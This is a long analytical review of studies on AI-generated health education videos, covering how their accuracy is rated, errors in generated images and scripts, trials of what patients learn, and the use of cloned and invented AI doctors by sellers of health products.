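Few researchers have had experts check the accuracy of generated health education videos. Ma and colleagues searched four databases in February 2026 and found 1,206 records, but only ten studies met their criteria. Five of the ten did not report their prompts, so other teams can't repeat the work. Six used no instrument to rate the videos, not even a scale of their own.

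The ten studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed don't support the claim in their abstract that videos did badly whenever researchers used an established scale, such as the five-point Global Quality Scale (GQS), and that most scored 2. By their count, only two of the studies used the GQS, and the results conflict. Shahrul and Syed Mohamed (2025) gave low scores to seven videos of orthodontic advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human evaluation of anesthesia education videos*, by Taskin and Yilmaz Ak (2026), two anaesthetists gave 20 AI-generated videos an average score of 4.45.

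### What the rating scales measure

The GQS is a single rating, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), of how well a video flows and how useful it is for teaching. It comes from a 2007 study of websites about inflammatory bowel disease.

DISCERN, published in 1999 for written information about treatments, is older still. It has 16 questions, each worth up to 5 points, for a maximum of 80. Many video studies use a shorter version called modified DISCERN, or mDISCERN, which has five yes/no questions. According to *Evaluating the reliability and quality of lupus nephritis educational content on TikTok*, these cover whether the video is clear, cites valid sources, is balanced, lists further sources and acknowledges uncertainty. Ma and colleagues list the anaesthesia study as using mDISCERN, but Taskin and Yilmaz Ak used the full version.

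The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) criteria give one point each for naming the author, attributing the information, disclosing interests and including a date.

None of these scales has a question about whether the pictures are correct. Suppose a named nurse explains insulin injections accurately, with sources, a date and a statement of who paid for the video, but the picture shows the needle going through a shirt. The video would get 4 out of 4 on the JAMA criteria and could get 5 out of 5 on mDISCERN. A rater who noticed the shirt might lower the GQS score, but nobody could tell from the score what was wrong. The scales can also score videos too low. *Quality and reliability of Chinese short videos on TikTok* notes that clips about kidney failure rarely met DISCERN's requirements on sources and dates, because DISCERN was designed for text.

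Researchers often add an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to show that their raters agree. In its simplest form,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{videos}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{videos}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{videos}}$ is the variation in scores due to real differences between the videos and $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to disagreement between raters. Taskin and Yilmaz Ak report an ICC of 0.84 for the GQS, so roughly 84% of the variation came from the videos. But if both raters overlook the same wrong picture, they agree perfectly, and the ICC is no lower for it.

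In the same study, Taskin and Yilmaz Ak had ChatGPT-5 score every video from its transcript and YouTube details, such as the title, channel and number of views, without access to the footage. The rank correlation between its scores and the anaesthetists' was 0.79 for the GQS and 0.90 for DISCERN. Taskin and Yilmaz Ak suggest that language models could help experts screen large collections of videos. The correlations could also mean that the anaesthetists were mostly rating the words, or that good scripts and good pictures tend to go together. But if software can largely reproduce a score without the pictures, the score is poor evidence that the pictures are right.

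There are other reasons to treat the average of 4.45 with caution. Taskin and Yilmaz Ak searched YouTube between July and September 2025 and counted a video as AI-generated if its uploader disclosed any use of generative AI, whether for the script, narration, avatar or editing, so a filmed demonstration with an AI-written script would count. Uploaders who disclose their use of AI may also be more careful than those who don't.

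The raters may also have been generous. *Assessing the accuracy and educational value of YouTube videos*, a study of 36 videos about another anaesthetic technique, reports an average GQS score of only 3.36, and even that looks too high. The same table lists 15 videos scoring 1 or 2, 16 scoring 3 and five scoring 4 or 5, so the average can be at most 2.86.

The comparison in the anaesthesia study is more informative, because the same two people rated both groups. The 20 human-made videos, from academic institutions and professional channels, averaged 4.62 on the GQS. The difference from the generated videos was 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The human-made videos scored clearly higher on DISCERN (68.5 against 62.8) and on the JAMA criteria (3.70 against 3.23). Taskin and Yilmaz Ak think this may reflect clearer references and disclosures.

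### Reasonable narration, wrong pictures

Scoring the images separately gives a very different result. For *Assessing the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Han, Jaafar and colleagues used three services to make patient videos about LASIK, PRK and SMILE, three operations that correct eyesight by reshaping the cornea. They compared these with professional videos from the American Academy of Ophthalmology and the equipment maker Zeiss. Three of the researchers, all with experience of this surgery, scored every video from 0 to 3 in four categories. One category was the medical accuracy of the images, where 0 meant no step looked right and 3 meant all of them did.

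| Operation | Professional video | InVideo | EasyVid | ClipTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASIK | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PRK | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| SMILE | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The three raters gave the nine AI videos a total of 8 out of a possible 81 points. The images were sharp, and no service scored significantly worse than the professional videos for clarity.

The services failed in different ways. InVideo drew on a stock library that seemed to contain no footage of these operations, so it used routine eye examinations and clips of unrelated kinds of surgery instead. EasyVid and ClipTalk made slideshows of AI-generated stills with a voice-over. Their images were nearly always related to eye surgery but included invented details, such as a laser beam coming out of the overhead surgical lamp. Such details are more dangerous than unrelated clips, because a patient might well notice that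 abdominal surgery doesn't belong in a video about eyes, but someone who has never seen the real equipment has no reason to doubt the lamp.

InVideo was the only one of the three services that accepted corrections. When Han and colleagues gave it a link to an article on LASIK, it added details from the article to the script. But it did not remove irrelevant clips or insert footage they had uploaded, so they could not fix the visuals, which needed the most correction.

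Slideshows inherit the faults of image generators, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes a test in which Temsah and colleagues made 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They judged 80.8% of the pictures anatomically wrong or invented, and 85.2% contained incorrect text. DALL-E 3 dates from 2023, so newer image models may well do better.

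Full synthesis adds movement, and with it more ways to go wrong. For Dağcı, Dost and Çam (2025), in *Potential Impacts of AI-Generated Videos on Nursing Care*, three nursing researchers made four clips with the first version of Sora and listed the mistakes they saw. Ma and colleagues count five clips, but the paper presents four:

- A nurse vaccinates a two-month-old baby through its clothing, without gloves and without holding the arm still.
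- A patient with diabetes tests his or her blood sugar without pricking a finger, and there is no visible test strip.
- A relative helps someone with lung disease use a nebuliser, which turns medicine into a mist. The nebuliser itself is missing, the mask doesn't fit, and its straps fasten themselves.
- Two nurses prepare for an operation in surroundings that aren't sterile, under a lamp with an unexplained object sticking out of it.

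The researchers praised the settings, noting the nurse's professional uniform and name badge, the natural light and the baby's realistic tears. These details make a clip convincing, but Sora got the procedures wrong. It got the blood test wrong even though the prompt named every step, from cleaning the fingertip to placing a drop of blood on the strip.

Dağcı and colleagues' list can't be used to estimate an error rate, because it covers only four clips and involved no scores or outside raters. It also mixes serious faults with trivial ones, counting both the injection through clothing and the vaccinating nurse's tense expression as mistakes. The list is useful because it shows errors that the usual scales would miss and gives the person making the video something to correct.

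Better prompts might have helped. Ma and colleagues write that all five studies with documented prompts required the tools to draw on authoritative evidence and clinical guidelines. But neither the four Sora prompts nor Han and colleagues' original prompt mentions a guideline. Han and colleagues' prompt asked only for a video that was "as anatomically and surgically accurate as possible". Even evidence-based prompts don't guarantee accuracy. According to Dağcı and colleagues, an earlier team gave Sora such prompts for cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and none of the videos showed the correct technique. Resuscitation was still MiniMax H3's hardest task in Tan and colleagues' 2026 test.

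### Mistakes in the script

Han and colleagues conclude that AI services can produce accurate narration, but it is safer to say that the scripts were better than the pictures. Their evidence about the scripts is also weaker than their evidence about the pictures. Only one script, ClipTalk's on SMILE, scored significantly below its professional counterpart, with 0.67 against 3. But each video had only three scores per category, and the researchers calculated that their test had a statistical power of 0.47, so it would have missed a difference of the size they were looking for about half the time. They also report that every service made some errors in its scripts. The professional videos got full marks in every category, whereas the AI videos got between 5 and 7.3 out of 9 for script accuracy, clarity and alignment combined.

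Shahrul and Syed Mohamed's orthodontic videos show that the words in a generated video can't be assumed to be sound. They used InVideo, VEED.IO, VideoGen, Lumen5 and Steve.AI, and their prompt named the websites of orthodontic associations in several countries as sources. According to Ma and colleagues, the videos still scored low for both content and quality, and Shahrul and Syed Mohamed judged them poor and of little relevance as advice on diet and cleaning teeth. Some of the tools may never have opened the websites, since naming a source in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the software reads it.

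*AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos* (Jones, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger sample to show the errors that occur when nobody checks the script. The team looked for careless AI videos on subjects that first-year medical students find hard. In February and March 2025 they ran ten searches, such as "urea cycle" and "how do enzymes work", on both YouTube and TikTok. Removing duplicates, off-topic results and videos in other languages left 1,082 videos. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each and flagged those with signs of AI. Three reviewers then watched the flagged videos in full.

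They classified 57 videos (5.3%) as slop, meaning material made mostly or entirely by AI with little apparent care for whether it is accurate or helpful. The rate was 5.8% on YouTube and 3.7% on TikTok. It varied far more by format within YouTube, where 37 of the 279 Shorts (13%) were slop, compared with 10 of the 535 ordinary videos (2%).

The real figure was probably higher than 5.3%, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, because their method could catch only obvious cases, not AI videos made well enough to pass as human. They also collected only direct search results, so they missed anything the platforms might have recommended next. They ran the searches before Sora 2 was released, and most of the slop they found was older than YouTube's own AI tools for making Shorts. The 5.3% is best treated as a minimum for early 2025. It isn't an error rate for AI videos, because the screening was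 more likely to catch bad ones.

Two of the researchers then sorted the faults in these 57 videos, and in six more they found separately, into 16 types. A few of the factual errors were absurd, such as the claim that biochemistry "allows the sun to rise and set". Most were plausible. One video described primary, secondary, tertiary and quaternary "proteins" as if they were different kinds of protein, when the words refer to levels of structure within a protein. Another confused the effect of adding more enzyme with that of adding more of the substance it acts on. A student who half understands the topic could easily accept either error.

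Jones and colleagues were particularly worried about analogies. One video compared a channel in a cell membrane to a beehive gate that worker bees open to let in the queen. Beehives have no such gate, and queens seldom leave. A bad analogy may do more harm than a wrong date or number, because it can make students feel that they have understood. The AI narrators also read "ETC", the abbreviation for "electron transport chain", as "et cetera".

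Some of the visuals were also wrong. One video showed DNA while the narrator talked about proteins, and another showed a meaningless diagram of a metabolic pathway with garbled labels. Viewers could not rely on others to point out the mistakes, because 37 of the 47 YouTube videos had no comments.

### What the videos leave out

A video can mislead patients by leaving something out, even if everything in it is accurate. Ma and colleagues list incomplete communication of risks among the concerns raised in earlier studies, but the studies they reviewed provide little data on it.

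Han and colleagues' raters judged whether the statements about each step were accurate, so a script that said nothing about complications could still get full marks. ClipTalk's videos lasted only 17 or 18 seconds. At a speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, that is some 45 words, hardly enough to describe an operation, let alone its possible complications. The professional videos ran for 40 to 55 seconds and scored a perfect 12 out of 12, but they lacked useful details that one of the AI services included, such as the anaesthetic drops the patient would receive. The same AI script promised that the entire procedure would be painless, but a patient also needs to know whether the eye will hurt afterwards.

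The full DISCERN has 16 questions, including one about the risks of each treatment, which mDISCERN drops. A video that never mentions a risk would score 1 instead of 5 on that question and lose only 4 of the 80 points. Taskin and Yilmaz Ak's AI videos averaged 62.8 in total, but without the scores for individual questions there is no way to tell whether they covered risks well.

In the audit of YouTube and TikTok, Jones and colleagues counted missing context as a separate fault. One video said that enzymes fit the molecules they act on "perfectly", which is true of only a few. Another treated "urea cycle disorder" as one disease, although there are several. These errors are hard for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the screen is obviously wrong. Before watching, the reviewer needs a list of what the video should contain. For a video about an operation, the list would include the common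 complications, the alternatives and the symptoms that should send a patient back to hospital.

### Ratings of newer tools

Cornelisse and colleagues designed their OMNI rubric, published in October 2026, partly because the established scales predate generative AI. Raters state how far they agree that an AI's answer meets each of ten standards. Accuracy, safety, completeness and recognition of uncertainty are separate standards, so raters can mark down a dangerous omission even when everything in the answer is accurate. Four pharmacists rated the generated images and videos, which did worse than the written answers in the study's other three tests. The format may be part of the reason, because the rubric has standards for references and completeness, and a clip lasting a few seconds can hardly meet either.

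The rubric has no separate score for pictures that contradict the narration. Clinicians using it also often disagreed. Across the four tests, pairs of clinicians chose the same point on the four-point scale only 31% to 53% of the time, and they agreed on whether a rating should be positive or negative 59% to 80% of the time. So a single clinician's approval is a fairly weak safeguard for a hospital's video.

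The most favourable recent result comes from a video that specialists had corrected. In *Comparing teacher-made and AI-assisted teaching videos for thyroid eye disease*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a five-minute lesson for trainee doctors. The language model DeepSeek wrote the script, and the service Dreamina generated pictures and short video segments. Specialists then spent 2.5 hours correcting inaccuracies, replacing distorted images, adjusting the pace of the voice-over and adding annotations.

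Six experts rated the AI-assisted video 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.56 for a video that a teacher had made from slides. They scored 12 points, and the AI-assisted video fell short on just one, whether it showed the diseased tissue accurately and without distortion. Four of the six experts gave it a 4 or 5 on this point, but the researchers' standard required at least five experts to do so. The pictures were the weakest part even though specialists had chosen and replaced images. The AI-assisted video took about 6.5 hours of human work, compared with 4.5 for the teacher's. Liu and colleagues separately tested how much the trainees learned.

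These studies tested quite different things, mostly with tools that are now old:

| Study | What the videos consisted of | When the researchers made or collected them |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Stock footage (InVideo) and slideshows of generated stills (EasyVid, ClipTalk) | By October 2024 |
| Dağcı and colleagues | Full synthesis with the first Sora | By March 2025 |
| Jones and colleagues | Mixed online videos with obvious signs of AI | February and March 2025 |
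| Shahrul and Syed Mohamed | Output of five online video makers, including the stock-footage tools InVideo and Lumen5 | By 2025 |
| Taskin and Yilmaz Ak | Mixed online videos with any disclosed use of AI | July to September 2025 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Full synthesis with Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 (and still images) | November 2025 |
| Liu and colleagues | Generated stills and short clips with an AI voice, corrected by specialists | December 2025 |

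None of these studies rated avatar videos separately or tested animation written as code, the two methods that give a hospital the most control over a video's words or images. There also appear to be no published expert ratings of complete health education videos from Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 or Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

Newer tools may have fixed some of the older faults. Current generators can create the clip that's needed, so they don't have to use footage of the wrong operation, and today's language models probably write better scripts than InVideo's did in 2024. But it would be risky to assume that videos now show procedures correctly, because MiniMax H3 did so in only 28% of its clips in Tan and colleagues' test.

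Until better ratings exist, a hospital can check the words and pictures separately. One clinician could read the transcript without watching the video and compare it with a list of facts and risks the video must include. Another could watch with the sound off and write down what each scene shows someone doing. If the second clinician writes "injects through the sleeve", the scene needs replacing, even if the narration is good.

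## Do patients and students learn from generated videos?

An accurate video may still teach its viewers nothing, so some researchers have tested what viewers learn. Haider and colleagues ran a pilot trial at the Mayo Clinic, published in May 2026. They wrote handouts about recovering from an operation, on subjects such as pain, drains and stitches, using established guidelines and major hospitals' patient materials. They based video scripts on the handouts and used HeyGen avatars to make nine videos, which averaged 59 seconds. They then randomly assigned 38 volunteers to the videos or the handouts and gave everyone a ten-question quiz. Three research fellows with medical degrees reviewed the quiz under a plastic surgeon's guidance.

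| Measure | Videos | Handouts | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score (out of 10) | 8.89 | 8.21 | 0.45 |
| Minutes spent on the material | 15.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |
| Clarity (out of 5) | 4.63 | 4.00 | 0.93 |
| Engagement (out of 5) | 4.05 | 3.32 | 0.81 |
| Perceived help with remembering (out of 5) | 4.42 | 3.37 | 1.38 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 or more conventionally counts as large. The quiz result is the only one in the table that was not statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 questions worse with the videos to 1.7 questions better. If the true Cohen's d were 0.45, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit or with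 none.

Participants felt that the videos helped them remember, but the quiz provides much weaker evidence that they did. The video group reported spending six minutes longer on the material and watched 78% of the videos on average, while the other group read 67% of the handouts. Any gain in knowledge could partly come from the extra study. The volunteers were hospital staff, researchers and students, and more than half had experience of postoperative care. Both groups scored above 80%, which left little room for improvement. Patients going home after surgery might know much less and find either format harder to follow.

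### When several things change at once

Haider and colleagues compared video with text, so their trial can't show whether a generated video teaches better or worse than a filmed one. In a study of hyperbaric oxygen treatment in Chongqing, the groups differed in even more ways. Patients having this treatment breathe oxygen in a pressurised chamber, where a lighter or an electronic device is a fire hazard. *Research on application effect of "personalized" video propaganda and education* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 208 patients who arrived between June and September 2023 with 215 who arrived over the next four months. The first group received a talk and a leaflet, and the second received both of these and a "personalised" video made with AI.

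Before entering the chamber, 13 patients in the first group (6.3%) were carrying prohibited items, compared with two in the second (0.9%). The share who followed every precaution throughout treatment rose from 44.2% to 68.8%. Few studies of generated video have measured actions like these that affect safety.

However, the second group also signed a confirmation, and staff kept revising their teaching through a quality-improvement cycle. Signing something about prohibited items could by itself make people check their pockets. Satisfaction doubled, from 46.6% to 93.4%, which a video alone is unlikely to have caused. The patients were also not randomly assigned, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the results. The study is decent evidence for the combined changes, but provides very little evidence about the effect of the AI video itself.

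The problem can be written as a sum. Let $L$, $F$, $G$ and $P$ be the average scores of people who receive a leaflet, a filmed video, a generated video with the same script, and a personalised generated video. Then

$$P - L = (F - L) + (G - F) + (P - G).$$

The three terms on the right are the effects of using video, generating it and personalising it. Suppose the scores are 6.0, 7.0, 6.9 and 7.6. Using video raised scores by 1.0 point, generating it lowered them by 0.1 and personalising it raised them by 0.7. Someone who compared only the leaflet with the personalised video would report the total, 1.6 points, as the improvement from AI video.

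Two trials from 2013, neither of which used a video generator, give good reason to expect that video itself helps people learn. In *Speak Fast, Use Jargon, and Don’t Repeat Yourself*, a randomised trial, patients leaving an emergency department were more likely to remember all the key instructions if they watched an online video than if they received standard care. In the other trial, Bloch and Bloch added video to written instructions for people looking after a sick child, and the carers' understanding of the follow-up plan rose from 59% to 91%.

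### Personalisation without a patient

*ED-Explain* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily personalisation and video get mixed together. It describes a system that gives a language model a patient's emergency department records and original discharge instructions. The model writes a plain account of what happened, what to do next and when to return, and a HeyGen avatar reads it aloud.

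No patient watched the videos as part of the ED-Explain study, which Ma and colleagues cite among research that supports the efficacy of generated video. Three emergency physicians rated instructions from 39 past visits, and they knew which ones came from the AI. On a five-point scale, the AI versions scored 4.1 for completeness, compared with 3.1 for the original instructions. They scored 3.9 for correctness, compared with 3.5, and 3.4 for accessibility to patients, compared with 2.9.

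Most of this improvement could come from the new text. The largest gain was in completeness, and the language model could draw on far more information than the original instructions contained. If patients understood the new text just as well on paper, the hospital would not need the avatar. Testing this would be simple, because ED-Explain produces the text before the video.

The physicians were mostly unsure whether the video would help a patient follow the instructions. They chose "maybe" in 72.7% of cases and thought it likely in only 22.7%. In eight of the 39 cases, they rated the AI version below the original on at least one measure. The most serious failure was an inaccurate account of a complicated treatment plan, where a patient would most need help.

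The comparison in the title of *Students prefer personalized, AI-generated educational videos over non-personalized, human-recorded videos* (2026) has a similar problem, because the students may have preferred the personalised content, the generated presentation or both. The comparison is still useful to a university, since filming a separate lecture for every student would be far too expensive. But it doesn't show whether generated lectures are as good as filmed ones when everyone gets the same content.

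The strongest evidence for personalisation comes from sound recordings. In *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 180 hospital patients in Lanzhou to ordinary teaching, a clone of a doctor's voice or a clone of the patient's own voice. All three groups received the same content for the same length of time. Scores for understanding and complying with the content averaged 73.2 out of 100 with ordinary teaching, 86.7 with the doctor's voice and 92.5 with the patient's own voice. ChatGPT-4 assigned the scores, and experts checked them.

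The comparison between the two cloned voices is the most informative, because both groups heard generated speech. A gain of nearly six points from changing only the voice is surprisingly large, so the result needs repeating at another hospital. Patients also knew which kind of teaching they were getting, and the novelty of hearing their own voice could have made them listen more closely. An avatar with the patient's own face may not have the same effect.

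### The same script, filmed and generated

Two studies published in summer 2026 come much closer to isolating the effect of generating a video. The larger one, *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026), asked 650 American adults to imagine having a dental implant. Each person watched one of five videos with identical instructions, presented by a real woman, a realistic avatar or a cartoon-like avatar. Some avatar viewers were told that AI had made the video. Participants took a five-question quiz that a dentist had helped to develop.

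People who saw the real woman answered 4.69 questions correctly on average. The average was about 0.10 lower for those who saw the undisclosed realistic avatar, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.25 lower to 0.06 higher. This is fairly good evidence that the avatar did not greatly reduce understanding. A harder quiz might have shown a small difference, since 73% of those who saw the real woman got every answer right.

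Participants said they intended to follow the instructions about equally with the real woman (6.52 out of 7) and the realistic avatar (6.53), a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. The cartoon-like avatar scored slightly lower, at 6.27. But the participants only imagined having surgery, so they had no pain, swelling or inconvenience that might lead them to ignore the advice.

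The choice of presenter may matter more than whether the presenter is generated. In a second experiment with 256 people, Benadof and colleagues compared a male and a female avatar. Women's intention to follow the instructions averaged 6.69 with the male avatar and 6.37 with the female avatar, although the women understood both equally well. The male avatar also wore a jacket, which may have made him look more authoritative. Researchers who compare one filmed person with one avatar can therefore mistake the effect of a face, voice or outfit for the effect of AI.

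In the other study, *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos*, Reichert, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) taught only 13 engineering students about fuel cells. The avatar and human-presented videos had the same narration, slides and length. After the first video, the students who saw the avatar had a median of 5 newly correct answers out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who saw the human. But the avatar group had started with fewer correct answers, so it had more room to improve.

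The students then watched the other version and rated both. They preferred the human, but the very small P values overstate the certainty of this result. The reported effect sizes imply that the main test treated about 700 ratings from just 13 people as independent. Still, Reichert and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that also found similar learning and a preference for human presenters, and a review of 15 studies that reached a similar conclusion.

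In a decisive trial, researchers would film a clinician reading a checked script, then generate a video of the clinician's avatar with the same words, slides, captions and length. They would randomly assign real patients to one version and test them immediately and again a few weeks later. Adding a leaflet group and a personalised group would let researchers estimate all three terms in the sum.

Such a trial should aim to rule out a meaningful loss, because failing to find a difference is easy with few participants. If the two versions are equally good, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of success is about

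$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quiz scores and $\Delta$ is the largest acceptable loss. With a standard deviation of 1.5 questions, about the same as in the Mayo Clinic pilot, and an acceptable loss of half a question, each group needs about 141 patients. This is a manageable number for a large hospital.

These comparisons all concern presenters. A trial of generated demonstrations, such as a clip of someone using an inhaler, should also have patients use a real device. Researchers should then count any mistakes the patients copied from the video, as with surgical trainees.

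### From satisfaction to recovery

Patients generally like these videos. Ma and colleagues report that most patients surveyed by Macri and colleagues in 2024 responded well to the AI presenter in a video explaining how to lie face down after eye surgery. Video suits this task because patients have to copy a physical position, but those who like the presenter may still hold the position incorrectly.

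In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, surgeons showed their six-minute video to 30 patients before operating on them. Three ophthalmologists had checked the script. On a five-point scale, patients rated the video 4.2 for improving their understanding of the surgery and 4.5 for easing their fears, though one wrote, "Just film your own video if you feel it's important." The study had no comparison group and did not test patients' knowledge. Two doctors from the patients' own department appeared as avatars, which may have encouraged polite answers.

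There is less evidence on knowledge, and most of it comes from tests taken within minutes of viewing. *Generative AI–Assisted Microlearning for Erectile Dysfunction Myth Reduction* (2026) reports a gain immediately after a three-minute video, but the study had no control group, so viewers may have improved because they had learned from the first test what to look for. Pellas reported in 2025 that trainee science teachers improved in task performance, retention and confidence after using AI-generated videos for problem-based learning. Ma and colleagues, who summarise the study, don't say what the comparison was, so the improvement can't be attributed to the videos being AI-generated.

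Knowledge can also fade quickly. In Liu and colleagues' study of lessons on thyroid eye disease, trainee doctors watched either an AI-assisted video or a teacher's video. Five minutes later, both groups had improved, with no significant difference between them. After a week, the gains had gone in both groups. A hospital that wants patients to remember for a month how to look after a wound probably needs to show them the video again.

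Evidence on whether patients follow advice comes mainly from the hyperbaric study, which changed several things at once, and from the voice-cloning trial. In that trial, patients who had heard their own cloned voice still followed their treatment better after a month (d = 0.74), and they had lower anxiety and depression scores and better quality of life in some areas. These results are the closest to a clinical outcome, but they come from audio. None of these studies shows that a generated video reduced infections, complications or readmissions. Calls to the clinic would be a useful intermediate measure. In the eye surgery study, six of the 27 patients who answered the later survey said the video had saved them from sending a message, but nobody checked this against message records.

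### Cheaper, simpler and in more languages

If a generated video teaches about as well as a filmed one, cost and convenience are good reasons to use it. Haider and colleagues made their nine videos in two to three hours, or about 13 to 20 minutes each, including preparing the scripts and checking quality. They had far less to correct than the specialists who worked on Liu and colleagues' lesson, because they started from handouts and needed only a presenter with subtitles and bullet points.

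Personalisation reduces the savings because a clinician has to check each ED-Explain video, whereas an ordinary video can be checked once and shown to thousands of patients. Luo and colleagues also found that commercial services took several to tens of minutes to generate one video, which is a long wait in a busy emergency department.

Translation is one of the more promising uses. In *Generative artificial intelligence for increasing accessibility* (2024), researchers translated Danish eye-care videos with software that also cloned the speaker and matched the lips to the new language. Ophthalmologists fluent in both languages found that every translation conveyed the general information, but they also found some inaccuracies and an inconsistent mix of formal and informal pronouns. The researchers did not test whether patients understood the videos. Errors are also hardest to catch when few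 hospital staff speak the language, which is when a hospital most needs translation.

Video could help people who struggle to read, but the studies have hardly tested it on them. The eye surgery script was at a seventh-grade reading level (about age 12), but readability formulas measure words and sentences, not whether a patient understood. Benadof and colleagues found that the realistic avatar worked about equally well at different levels of education, while the cartoon-like avatar did more harm among people with less education, so a simpler-looking character may not be easier to learn from. But their participants had all signed up for online surveys, so probably few had serious difficulty reading.

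Generated videos should be faster to update, although none of these studies measured how much faster. Patients in the eye surgery study wanted to know when they could drive and how long the redness would last. To answer these questions, the surgeons could add two sentences to the script and regenerate the narration without returning to a studio. They would still have to check the new version and replace the old one wherever patients might find it.

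## How is generated video used to impersonate doctors and sell health products?

Avatars give sellers of fake remedies the same advantages they give hospitals, a friendly face and a script that can be changed in minutes. In May 2026 a Facebook advert appeared to show Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in New Zealand, telling a television journalist that a product reversed glaucoma, though she had never said this. On Instagram, a fictitious doctor named Dr. John Valentine, who appears in surgical scrubs, has told his followers that soaking their feet in hydrogen peroxide resets the immune system.

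The advert used a cloned doctor, meaning a deepfake of a real, named physician, whereas Dr. Valentine is an invented doctor, an avatar presented as a physician. Athni (2026) tries to sort these deceptions into types in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*, which covers both AI impersonation and AI physicians. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, describes how a false claim gains credibility from the professional identity attached to it and so explains why a cloned doctor is so useful to a fraudster.

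Sellers who clone a real doctor use a reputation that took decades to build, so one advert can persuade people who have never seen the account before. An invented doctor has no reputation, so sellers usually have to build an audience first. However, some accounts build a following with cloned doctors, and some companies pay to show invented ones to strangers.

### How an audience becomes income

Taylor Coffman, an actor who writes about health, came across Dr. Valentine when a relative sent her the hydrogen peroxide video. She knew the advice was nonsense, but the relative replied that "this is a doctor and you're not", according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The Dr. Valentine account had more than 1.3 million followers in January 2026. Indicator found over two dozen accounts with synthetic medical staff, with a combined total of more than 8.5 million followers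 or subscribers.

The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es spent the summer of 2026 tracing how such accounts make money. Maldita.es' *YouTube’s fake doctors* covers 1,046 YouTube channels, *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* covers 250 Instagram profiles, and *From Doctors to Healers* covers 232 Facebook accounts. For *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours*, Maldita.es looked more closely at 20 of the YouTube channels, which promised to cure cancer. The accounts had several sources of income:

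| Source of income | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advertising | YouTube, out of what advertisers pay | 45% of the channels promising to cure cancer |
| Channel membership | Viewers, every month | €1.99 to €24.99 on a Spanish-language channel with 1.6 million subscribers |
| Guides and e-books | Viewers | €4.99 to €24.99 on sites linked from Facebook |
| Supplements | Viewers, often through Amazon | €29.59 to €40.76 |
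| Charged text messages | Viewers who enter a phone number | €1.45 per message, stated in small print |

Supplements were the most common product on Instagram, where 56.4% of the 250 profiles linked to sites selling them, mainly Amazon. Another 30.8% promoted books or PDFs. The person behind an account often doesn't need a product of their own. In affiliate marketing, a seller gives each promoter a coded link and pays a commission on sales made through it. Maldita.es thinks the Amazon links may work this way. One invented "holistic expert" advertised a book of natural remedies as her own, although it had another writer's name on it and 23 accounts were selling it.

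These videos can make a profit even if very few viewers buy anything. An AI-generated Sardinian grandmother promotes a "detox" supplement priced at $37.99. If the commission were 10%, one sale would earn about $3.80, more than the $2.40 cost of a 30-second clip from MiniMax H3.

Other accounts sell nothing, at least at first. *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, describes 18 TikTok accounts, several of which had cloned real surgeons. Most were not obviously selling anything. Science Feedback suspects that their owners wanted to build a large following and earn money from it later. TikTok's rewards programme pays for videos longer than a minute from accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Several of the 18 accounts had many times the required number of followers.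 Owners can also sell the accounts themselves.

The buyer of such an account may have no interest in health. In June 2026, the Taiwan FactCheck Center and Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security examined 74 YouTube channels with AI doctors. Wei-Ting Chen's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* reports that 15 of them had switched overnight to subjects such as government subsidies, financial crises and war. Characters are just as easy to replace. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* describes an account that began with a lemon in a white coat, which was replaced by a doctor with Asian features and then by Dr. Marlon Campbell, a Black American character who promotes a brand of supplements.

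### Companies that pay for adverts

A company that buys adverts doesn't need to build a following first. *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Indicator and six partner newsrooms found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts in the marketing of diet and health apps. The reporters traced the marketing to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company. They also found invented reviews, and real physicians whose names were used without their consent. Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* reports tens of thousands of adverts on Meta's platforms.

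*У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the investigation, reports that the adverts showed one of the invented experts, an endocrinologist called Elizabeth Hartman, in at least 40 different photographs, some of them AI-generated. Some of the apps asked users about illnesses, allergies and pregnancy and then offered a "personalised" programme, but the programme stayed the same when the reporters changed their answers.

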